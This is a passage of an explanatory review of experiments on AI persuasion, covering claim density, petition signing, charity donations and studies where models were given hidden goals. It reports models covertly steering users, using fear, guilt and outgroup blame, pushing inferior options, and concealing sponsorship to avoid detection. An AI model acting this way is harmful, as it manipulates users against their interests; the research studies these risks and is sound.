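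Thirteen data points are enough to show that conditions with more claims tended to persuade more. The R² for all claims is 0.89, and the usual approximation for a correlation puts the true value between about 0.67 and 0.97, which is strong even at the low end. For accurate claims alone, the R² is 0.75 and the range is about 0.36 to 0.92. Because the two ranges overlap so much, the difference between the R² values is weak evidence about whether false claims work as well as true ones.

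A high R² could arise just because slow humans cluster at one end of the plot and fast models at the other, so the researchers checked each side separately. They found an R² of 0.89 among the humans and 0.90 among the AI conditions. The human figure is weak evidence, though, because the first two experiments had only four groups of human persuaders, and four unrelated points would lie that close to a line about 6 per cent of the time.

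The plot cannot show cause either, because the conditions also differed in the length and speed of messages and in whether a person or a machine wrote them. The researchers partly addressed this by analysing individual conversations. When they considered the numbers of claims and words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than the AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1). With the restricted AI included, they were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second is consistent with the debaters persuading more per claim.

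Two other explanations for the AI's lead have less support. Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude won their quiz by sounding certain, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and conversations with more of these words were more persuasive. In the expert comparison, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. The humans may also have chosen a less effective approach, since they could argue as they liked while the AI had the information prompt. But the 71 per cent of human conversations in which persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones.

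### False claims and the reasons why numbers persuade

Participants were poor at noticing when their partner got things wrong. The team checked every claim with an automated system that searched the web, and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and this rating was 0.05, so one accounted for 0.25% of the variation in the other. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

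This looks different from the quiz, where people learned to discount a misleading Claude, probably because a quiz taker sometimes knows the answer and notices a false claim. Someone who hears what a housing policy cost last year usually can't check it during the conversation. False claims were avoidable, since some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But the participants' own judgement gave persuaders little reason to be careful.

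Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more, and say that their data cannot separate them:

- Each claim may add a little to the case.
- A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener.
- People may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

Whether this kind of influence is manipulation depends partly on why people change their minds. If a woman changes her mind because the seventh fact answered her main objection, she has been reasoning, and the conversation could count as rational persuasion if the facts are true. If the number of facts persuaded her, she has used a mental shortcut, and El-Sayed and colleagues include exploiting such shortcuts in their conditions for manipulation. An experiment could test this by adding true claims that have little bearing on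 the question. If people respond only to the number of arguments, the added claims should still persuade them.

The researchers note that a model's long, rapid replies may also leave participants less chance to think of counterarguments than a debater's short, slow ones. Psychologists expect opinions formed with less thought to fade faster, and the team was able to check this.

### Five to ten months later

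In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations:

| | Straight after the conversation | 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

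About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The human effect may have disappeared, or the experiment may have been too small to detect what was left.

Most of the loss probably came early. The levers study had found that roughly 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and David Rand put the British figure at about half in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). An effect that kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month would be far too small to detect after ten months. The two studies covered different issues and models, but together they suggest that opinions return most of the way within weeks and then stay slightly changed. This pattern may not hold for every kind of belief, since the drop in belief in conspiracy theories had not faded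 after two months.

The 1.9 points that remained make it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers, since they would be unlikely to keep that up many months later. The AI's effect also did not fade faster than the human one, as it might have if the AI's speed had merely overwhelmed people. However, the team did not preregister the follow-up or test whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters because people may talk to a chatbot every day.

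### How far the result extends

The text-chat format that Hackenburg and colleagues used suited the models. They disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could secretly use a chatbot, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Both rules may have slowed persuaders who would normally paste in prepared answers. The canvassers could not use their voices and faces, which they rely on in their usual work, though the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The study did not test persuasion by a participant's friends or doctor, or by experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

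Critics have mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what follows from them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, calls the set-ups contrived and places current AI's persuasive ability between that of the average person and the average professional. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and influencing the public at large, and gives AI's apparently modest effect in the world more weight than the experiments. But Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what models can do, for practical and ethical reasons. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI leads the experts by about five points but denies that this lead has carried over into real-world persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*,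 makes the milder point that real-world influence may be harder to achieve.

The critics' argument is about reach, so it does not affect the finding about throughput. That finding comes from one team, and outsiders can check only part of it. The data and analysis code are public, but the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts. They contain personal data, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Without the transcripts, other researchers can recalculate the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion but cannot recount the claims.

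## Experiments on actions and on manipulative tactics

The studies of voters and debaters measured people's stated opinions, while the manipulation ban concerns their behaviour. A person may decide that a charity deserves support and never donate, or may have thought so for years and donate only when asked. The opinion experiments suggest that chatbots persuade mainly through ordinary argument, by supplying many facts quickly. Those experiments would be a fair guide to the behaviour the law covers if facts also moved people to act. Researchers have tested whether facts do this, using petitions, donations and purchases, and have also tested whether manipulative tactics make a model more effective.

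### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They ran two preregistered experiments in the United Kingdom, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people and 17,950 responses. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, from organisations such as Save the Children, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Compassion in World Farming. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation, then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

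The researchers told the models to get the person to sign without revealing this aim, so the conversations were a form of covert steering. About a fifth of participants were in the control group and chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling or fluoride.

To sign, participants had to open the petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished every step. A completed signature is better evidence of action than a stated willingness to sign, although signing takes little more than a minute and may lead to some unwanted emails.

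In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different prompts and two new petitions, so the increase does not show that the newer models are more persuasive.

The conversations had a smaller effect on giving and raising money than on signing petitions. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the persuasive conversation raised donations by 4.9 per cent of the bonus, or about 8p. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking the screen up to 100 times. Those who had the persuasive conversation made 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant when a single petition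 about child poverty was excluded. When participants could redirect the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, those who had heard the persuasive case were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. Signing may have risen most because the models had argued for signing rather than giving.

These effects are as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging in other randomised experiments on petitions, and often larger. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the earlier studies differ a lot from one another. Their own participants were also paid to have the conversation, which a campaign's targets would not be.

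The control group answered questions about the petition but heard nothing more about it before being invited to sign. Some of the effect on signing may therefore come from seven minutes of attention to the cause, regardless of what the model said. A second control group that read a neutral description of the petition would help separate the effect of attention from that of persuasion.

### Changing minds and prompting action

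In both experiments, the correlation between the chatbots' effects on opinion and their effects on petition signing did not differ significantly from zero. It was 0.05 in the first experiment, which tested 15 versions of the chatbot made by combining five models with three types of prompt. It was 0.18 in the second, which compared eight strategies. These results therefore don't show that researchers can use opinion surveys to find out which chatbots are best at getting people to act.

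These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals. They do not show that the people who signed were different from those who changed their minds. They also rest on few data points. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for a correlation r across n points is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)),

which gives roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. A moderate link, or even a strong one in the second experiment, could have escaped notice. The researchers' summary, that they saw "no evidence of a correlation", is accurate, but it is weaker than saying that there is none.

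The evidence on learning is firmer. In the first experiment, versions of the chatbot whose users reported learning more from the conversation also changed opinion more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. By the same formula, the intervals for these correlations run from about 0.65 to 0.96 and from −0.62 to 0.39, so they do not overlap. The second experiment gave almost the same correlations, 0.85 and −0.16, but from only eight strategies.

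In the first experiment, models told to argue with information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other prompts. But signing rose by about 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the others. The information prompt greatly increases claim density, which best predicted changes of opinion in earlier experiments.

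One reason for the gap is that the models changed opinions mostly among people who did not already strongly support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. A woman who already thinks that farmers should not keep pigs in cages has little to learn, so her rating barely moves, but a conversation may lead her to sign a petition she would otherwise have ignored. An undecided man might learn a lot, move from 3 to 4 on the seven-point scale and still not sign.

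Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes the minds of the unconvinced, from mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' ratings were already too high to rise further, and concluded that this did not explain the difference between the two groups. They found the difference in exploratory analysis, however, so it should be tested separately.

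### Strategies for getting people to act

The second petition experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each. Most came from psychological research on how to turn intentions into actions.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose among all the strategies below | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
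| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Use vivid images to arouse empathy and moral outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
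| Information about impact | Give evidence that individual actions produce results | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

Information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions in the levers study and one of the best here, but it was the weakest for getting people to sign. Even so, its effect on signing was more than two-thirds that of the strongest strategy. The strategies' effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points, whereas some strategies had ten times as large an effect on support for the petition as others. A campaign that wanted signatures would gain something by choosing the right strategy, but probably more by getting more people to start the conversation.

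These results also do not show that people sign for bad reasons. Someone who agrees with a petition and makes a plan to sign it has not lost control of her decision, and evidence that signatures make a difference is a relevant reason to sign. Commitment escalation is closer to manipulation because it exploits a mental shortcut, people's wish to seem consistent with what they have just said. Emotional activation may or may not be manipulative, depending on whether the outrage fits the facts.

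The strategies that rely most on psychological pressure were at most a few points more effective than plain information. The comparison is imprecise because the models could still use facts under the other prompts and appeal to emotion under the information prompt. But the experiment does rule out the simplest version of the claim about ordinary argument, that more facts about an issue increase every kind of influence.

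### Raising money for charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* ended with an experiment on donations, carried out in spring 2026. Its design favoured the human side. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and had them raise money for the same charity. Their pay and prizes were the same as in the opinion experiment. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

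After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The control group had discussed a non-political topic.

| | Extra share of the £1 bonus donated, compared with control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3 points | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 points | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI's lead over canvassers | 14.7 points | 11.3 to 18.1 |

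The AI raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers did, a lead of 14.7 points, or 14.7 pence per person. It did so partly by persuading more people to give. The share of participants who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI. Even if all those extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 pence of the lead, so most of it came from larger gifts.

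This result gives some support to factual argument, since the AI's strategy was to present facts, but those facts concerned what a donation would do, not how serious the problem was, and the researchers did not compare this prompt with any other. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the petition team had studied, including emotion and regret. The biggest differences were in helping them plan (15.0 points) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6). The difference was smaller for the impact of donations (10.3), the only strategy in the AI's instructions. The model may have used tactics it was not told to use, or participants who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything. The researchers raise the second possibility.

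The researchers slowed the AI to human speed when they tested opinions, but not in this experiment, so it is unknown whether speed explains the AI's lead in donations. The canvassers again had to work in text, and giving away a pound that one has just received is easier than giving from one's own savings.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this choice. The difference between the two was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

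That disappearance matters less for actions than for opinions, because donated money has still been given after the effect fades, and a signature or an unwise investment may also be hard to undo. Someone who wants to influence a single decision needs the effect to last only until the person makes it.

### A model with instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind told a model to manipulate people, which neither the petition nor the donation experiment did. Their nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Google used early results in the safety report that compares the model with its capability thresholds.

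All participants met one-sided information. A third turned over cards, a third talked to a model with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, and a third talked to a model with the same hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The studies covered three subjects:

- **Public policy:** participants considered a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and give up part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group.
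- **Finance:** they divided a hypothetical £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real £1 bonus on their plan.
- **Health:** they compared two food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and exchange part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers told participants afterwards.

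The researchers counted participants who initially leaned against the model's side as having changed their belief if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side counted if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
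|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
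| Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Bought a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people for whom it happened divided by the number for whom it did not. In finance, 327 people switched sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, against 153 and 282 in the card group, so the odds ratio is

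(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.4.

The percentage who switched was only 1.9 times as high, at 65 per cent against 35 per cent. Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of percentages will overestimate effects like this one.

#### Where manipulation worked better

Instructions to manipulate gave the model no detectable advantage in public policy. In finance, they increased the share of people who strengthened their view by about 7 points. In health, they increased both measures of belief, by about 9 and 14 points. On the six measures of action, the manipulative model never led the other model by more than about 2.4 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The margin of error was up to 4 points either way, so a small advantage is still possible.

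In the health experiment, the manipulative prompt may have worked better because the model's replies had more content, not because they were manipulative. Without manipulative instructions, the model strengthened people's views less than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and not very helpful, and the researchers suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it dull. The manipulative prompt raised its average helpfulness rating from 2.7 to 3.2 out of 5.

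The cards were also unusually effective in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users. Every result is measured relative to the cards, so a persuasive set of cards makes the model seem less persuasive.

#### Belief and action

Here too, changes in belief did not always come with changes in action. In finance, both models changed far more beliefs than the cards did, but they had a significant effect on only one of the two actions, staking the bonus. In public policy, both increased petition signing by 5 to 7 points but did not significantly increase donations. In health, they affected neither action, even where the manipulative model had changed beliefs.

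For the measures of action, participants saw a petition that matched their final view and could stake their bonus on the investment plan they had chosen, whichever fund it favoured. Someone who ignored the model's advice could therefore still invest, so the rise in staking may reflect greater confidence after a long conversation as well as compliance with that advice.

Participants in India differed from those in Britain and America on almost every measure. In public policy and health, they were more willing to commit to an action but strengthened their beliefs less often. This comparison includes the card groups, so it may reflect how readily people in each sample agree to requests rather than how they respond to AI.

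### Counting manipulative cues

To measure process harm, the team counted eight kinds of manipulative cue: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or maligning an outside group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model, acting as a judge, marked the cues it found in every reply in the public policy conversations.

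It marked at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent from the model with only a hidden goal. Fear, guilt and blaming an outside group were the most common. If cues fell at random among replies, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one in

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37%

of cases with the hidden goal alone, and about 84 per cent with manipulative instructions. Real cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

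The 8.8 per cent is notable because that model had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. It could follow both and still appeal to fear or guilt. The researchers also simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model had manipulative instructions, 22.3 per cent when it had the hidden goal, and 1.9 per cent when its task was only to help the person decide. These rates were higher than those with real participants, but they suggest that an aim to persuade is enough to bring out some manipulative behaviour.

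These results depend on the judge, which was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time. In a small check using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, and agreement between experts and ordinary raters was slightly below 0. The absolute rates are therefore rough, but the difference between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is more reliable because the same judge assessed both models.

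#### Cues and success

In public policy, the manipulative model used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other model but persuaded people about equally well. Within individual conversations, participants were less likely to side with the model, or act in line with it, when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. Akbulut and colleagues corrected these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

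The correlations do not show that guilt backfires. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant has resisted its other arguments. The team also did not adjust for testing many cues against four outcomes, so some of the links may be due to chance. An experiment that randomly assigned one cue to each group would show whether guilt backfires.

The team counted manipulative cues only in public policy, the one subject in which manipulative instructions made no difference to the outcome. Nobody knows how often the model manipulated people in finance and health, where the instructions seemed to help. It would therefore be too strong to conclude, even for this model, that manipulation adds nothing.

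Users' ratings did little to reveal the manipulation. On public policy, users rated the manipulative model 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other model 4.25. They rated the manipulative model slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70), so some of them may have noticed the manipulation.

### Advisers that promote the worse option

True facts may be enough to argue one side of a political question, but arguing for a clearly worse option is a different task. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested the second task in an experiment first released as *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) and published in September 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

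The 233 participants faced either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to deal with a fight with a close friend. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The inferior financial options included a product that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The inferior emotional options included avoidance and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers:

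- a neutral adviser;
- a manipulative adviser with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option;
- a manipulative adviser with the same objective and a set of established psychological strategies.

The manipulative advisers raised the odds that people preferred the worse option by a factor of roughly 5 to 8. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reports that people chose poor options five to eight times more often, which confuses odds with frequency. If 25 per cent of people would normally prefer the worse option, the odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 5 makes them 5 to 3, or 62.5 per cent. This is an increase of 37.5 points, but only 2.5 times as many people prefer the worse option.

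Even so, the effect is large, and the hidden objective alone was enough to produce it. The Standard reports that the manipulation did not need aggressive sales tactics or complex psychological techniques, which agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that manipulative instructions often add little to a hidden goal. But the published percentages imply only about 37 to 41 people for each combination of adviser and type of decision, so the researchers could have missed a moderate additional effect from psychological strategies.

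Most participants also thought the advisers had helped them:

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the adviser helpful, financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional decisions | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

In the financial decisions, 28.9 per cent of participants whose adviser used psychological strategies reported signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose adviser had only the hidden objective. This difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the strategies made manipulation easier to notice but were not needed to achieve it, so a company that wanted to avoid attention would do better to leave them out.

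#### Tactics that look like ordinary advice

The researchers also classified the tactics that appeared in the conversations. Pleasure induction (making the user feel good), charm, diverting attention and offering justifications together made up 82 per cent of the tactics in financial decisions and 84 per cent in emotional ones. Guilt and urgency together made up about 5 per cent in each. Fabrication accounted for 3.9 per cent in financial decisions and 1.9 per cent in emotional ones.

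None of the four common tactics is among the eight cues that Google DeepMind counted, so a company that checked its savings chatbot only for those cues could miss most of what Sabour and colleagues found. The chatbot might praise the woman for thinking about her future, dwell on the fund's best year and change the subject when she asked about fees, all without threatening her or lying.

What looks like ordinary argument may not be rational persuasion. The advisers in this experiment gave reasons for an option that was worse for the user. Checking each statement for accuracy might turn up little wrong, but comparing the recommended option with the other three would reveal the problem. This complicates the idea that models persuade mainly through ordinary argument, although that idea fits the evidence on opinions in political conversations well, and the petition experiments reproduced the pattern.

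The study measured changes in preference, not purchases, so the gap between attitude and behaviour may apply here too. The experiment was also small and used hypothetical scenarios. However, because the researchers decided which option was best, they could show that the influence left people preferring a worse choice, which most persuasion experiments cannot do.

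## Experiments in which users do not know what the model is steering towards

The experiments by Google DeepMind and by Sabour and colleagues gave models goals that users did not know about, but they mainly measured how much the models influenced people. Other researchers have looked more closely at what people notice. "Unaware" can mean three things here.

A person is unaware of the stimulus if she does not perceive it, like the iced-tea drinkers who were shown a brand name for 23 milliseconds. She is unaware of the aim if she reads every word but does not know what the persuader wants, like the woman whose savings chatbot takes its instructions from the fund's seller. She is unaware of the influence if she does not realise that the conversation changed her decision. The narrow sense of "subliminal" covers only unawareness of the stimulus, while the Commission's broad sense also covers unawareness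 of the influence. With a text chatbot, a person can be unaware only of the aim or the influence.

People can know what someone is trying to get them to do and still not notice the influence, even when no computer is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. Everyone could see the price, and estate agents know why sellers ask for more. Yet the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, relied on the listed price as heavily as the students did. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had based their judgement on the house and the neighbourhood.

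### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a hidden commercial aim on 2,012 American eBook readers. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20 per cent of the time.

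Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without marking them as sponsored. Others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the simplest version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the persuading version, it also had instructions to nudge users towards the sponsored books. The persuading version had two variants. One added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled each of them "Sponsored". The other added an instruction for the model to hide its intent.

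| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so a conversational format alone does not explain the effect. Instructing the models to persuade raised the share of users who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

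To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. It therefore combines two quantities. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3 per cent of participants noticed some bias, and the books they named were sponsored 80.1 per cent of the time:

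0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179.

The low score mostly reflects people who noticed nothing. Those who did become suspicious usually knew which book the chatbot had been pushing.

#### What the chatbot did to the other books

The chatbot praised sponsored books lavishly, tied them to the user's tastes and mentioned their popularity with other readers. It raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Its descriptions of sponsored books were about 67 words longer than those of unsponsored books. It rarely made up information, but did so about 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books.

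This treatment of the other books was more closely linked to success than the praise was. Conversations were about 21 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice when the chatbot gave caveats only for the unsponsored books, and about 19 points more likely when it gave flat descriptions only for those books. Tailoring to the user was associated with an increase of about 12 points. The chatbot chose its own tactics, so these associations may not be causal. It might have used these tactics more with users who were already leaning towards a sponsored book.

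In the political experiments, chatbots persuaded by supplying many facts. Here the descriptions of sponsored books sounded more confident and less analytical than those of other books, and persuasion seemed to depend on the difference in how the chatbot treated the options. A shopper who checked each sentence about the sponsored book would not discover that the chatbot had said too little about the others.

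#### The cost of concealment

Hiding its intent made the chatbot harder to catch but less persuasive. The ordinary persuading chatbot gained about 41 percentage points over the 20 per cent expected by chance, and the concealing one gained about 21. Concealment cut the share of users who noticed any bias from 22.3 to 14.6 per cent. A seller who hid the chatbot's intent would therefore lose about half of the extra sales, and about 8 fewer customers in 100 would become suspicious.

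The two results probably have the same cause. To seem impartial, the concealing model described the other books more fully and tailored its pitch less, so its sponsored descriptions were 29 words longer than the others instead of 67. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences in tactics account for 57 per cent of the gap in persuasion, and that adding measures of language and length raises this to over 90 per cent. They call the concealing chatbot the most worrying version because users still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate seen with the search page. But more than three-quarters of users noticed nothing even when the model had no instruction to hide its steering, so a seller may have little reason to include that instruction.

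#### Whether people wanted the books

Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Most people in every group took the dollar, which suggests that few of them cared much which book they had picked, so the researchers are generous in concluding that the chatbots created real conviction. The result does show that people persuaded by the chatbot valued their choice no less than people who had used the search page.

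The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuading versions and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points with the search page, which was not significant. If about 35 per cent of people in the persuading versions had kept the book at first, roughly one in seven of them changed their minds after the disclosure. Those people, at least, would have wanted to know the aim of the persuasion before choosing.

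Little was at stake in the choice, since most people can enjoy a second-best novel. The study also covered only one shopping session. Its results may not carry over to someone choosing an investment fund, who would have more to lose from bad advice and more reason to check it.

### Labels and warnings

The warning and the "Sponsored" labels removed the main reason participants were unaware of the model's aim. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may have helped a little. The comparison is not strictly random, because the researchers tested the labelled version two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people. Both groups came from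 the same website and passed the same screening.

The detection score was highest in the labelled version, at 35.1 per cent, but it is a poor measure of how many people read the labels. The survey question was about bias, and shoppers who saw a product openly marked as sponsored might not have called that bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. The models sometimes undermined the label by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

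In the soft-drink experiment by Verwijmeren and colleagues, a warning did protect thirsty students from a subliminal message, perhaps because someone who expects a hidden brand name can distrust a sudden urge for that brand. A warning may have been less useful to the book shoppers because, even if they knew that the chatbot favoured some books, they still relied on it to describe the others.

Other labels state only that an AI wrote a message. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant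 effect on how far opinions moved. Readers may have judged the arguments on their merits, regardless of who wrote them. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act may still be worth having for other reasons, such as preventing impersonation, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to weaken persuasion.

### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant suggested the next few words, without presenting an argument that users could resist. These users were more likely to argue for the assistant's side in the post, and their opinions in a later survey leaned the same way.

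Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as fixed text, so exposure to the arguments cannot fully explain it. People may become attached to a view by writing in its defence, even when an assistant supplies some of the words.

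The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. This matches the result with the labelled books and is in one way more troubling, since people usually hold an opinion on a social issue for longer than a preference between two novels.

### Analysts and an agent with a preference

Shoppers and crowd workers may not try very hard, but Anthropic tested professionals on their own kind of work in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The paper describes the usual assumption as a division of labour in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

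*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. For about an hour, participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find out whether an advisory programme had made farms more productive at a fictional agricultural cooperative. They then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

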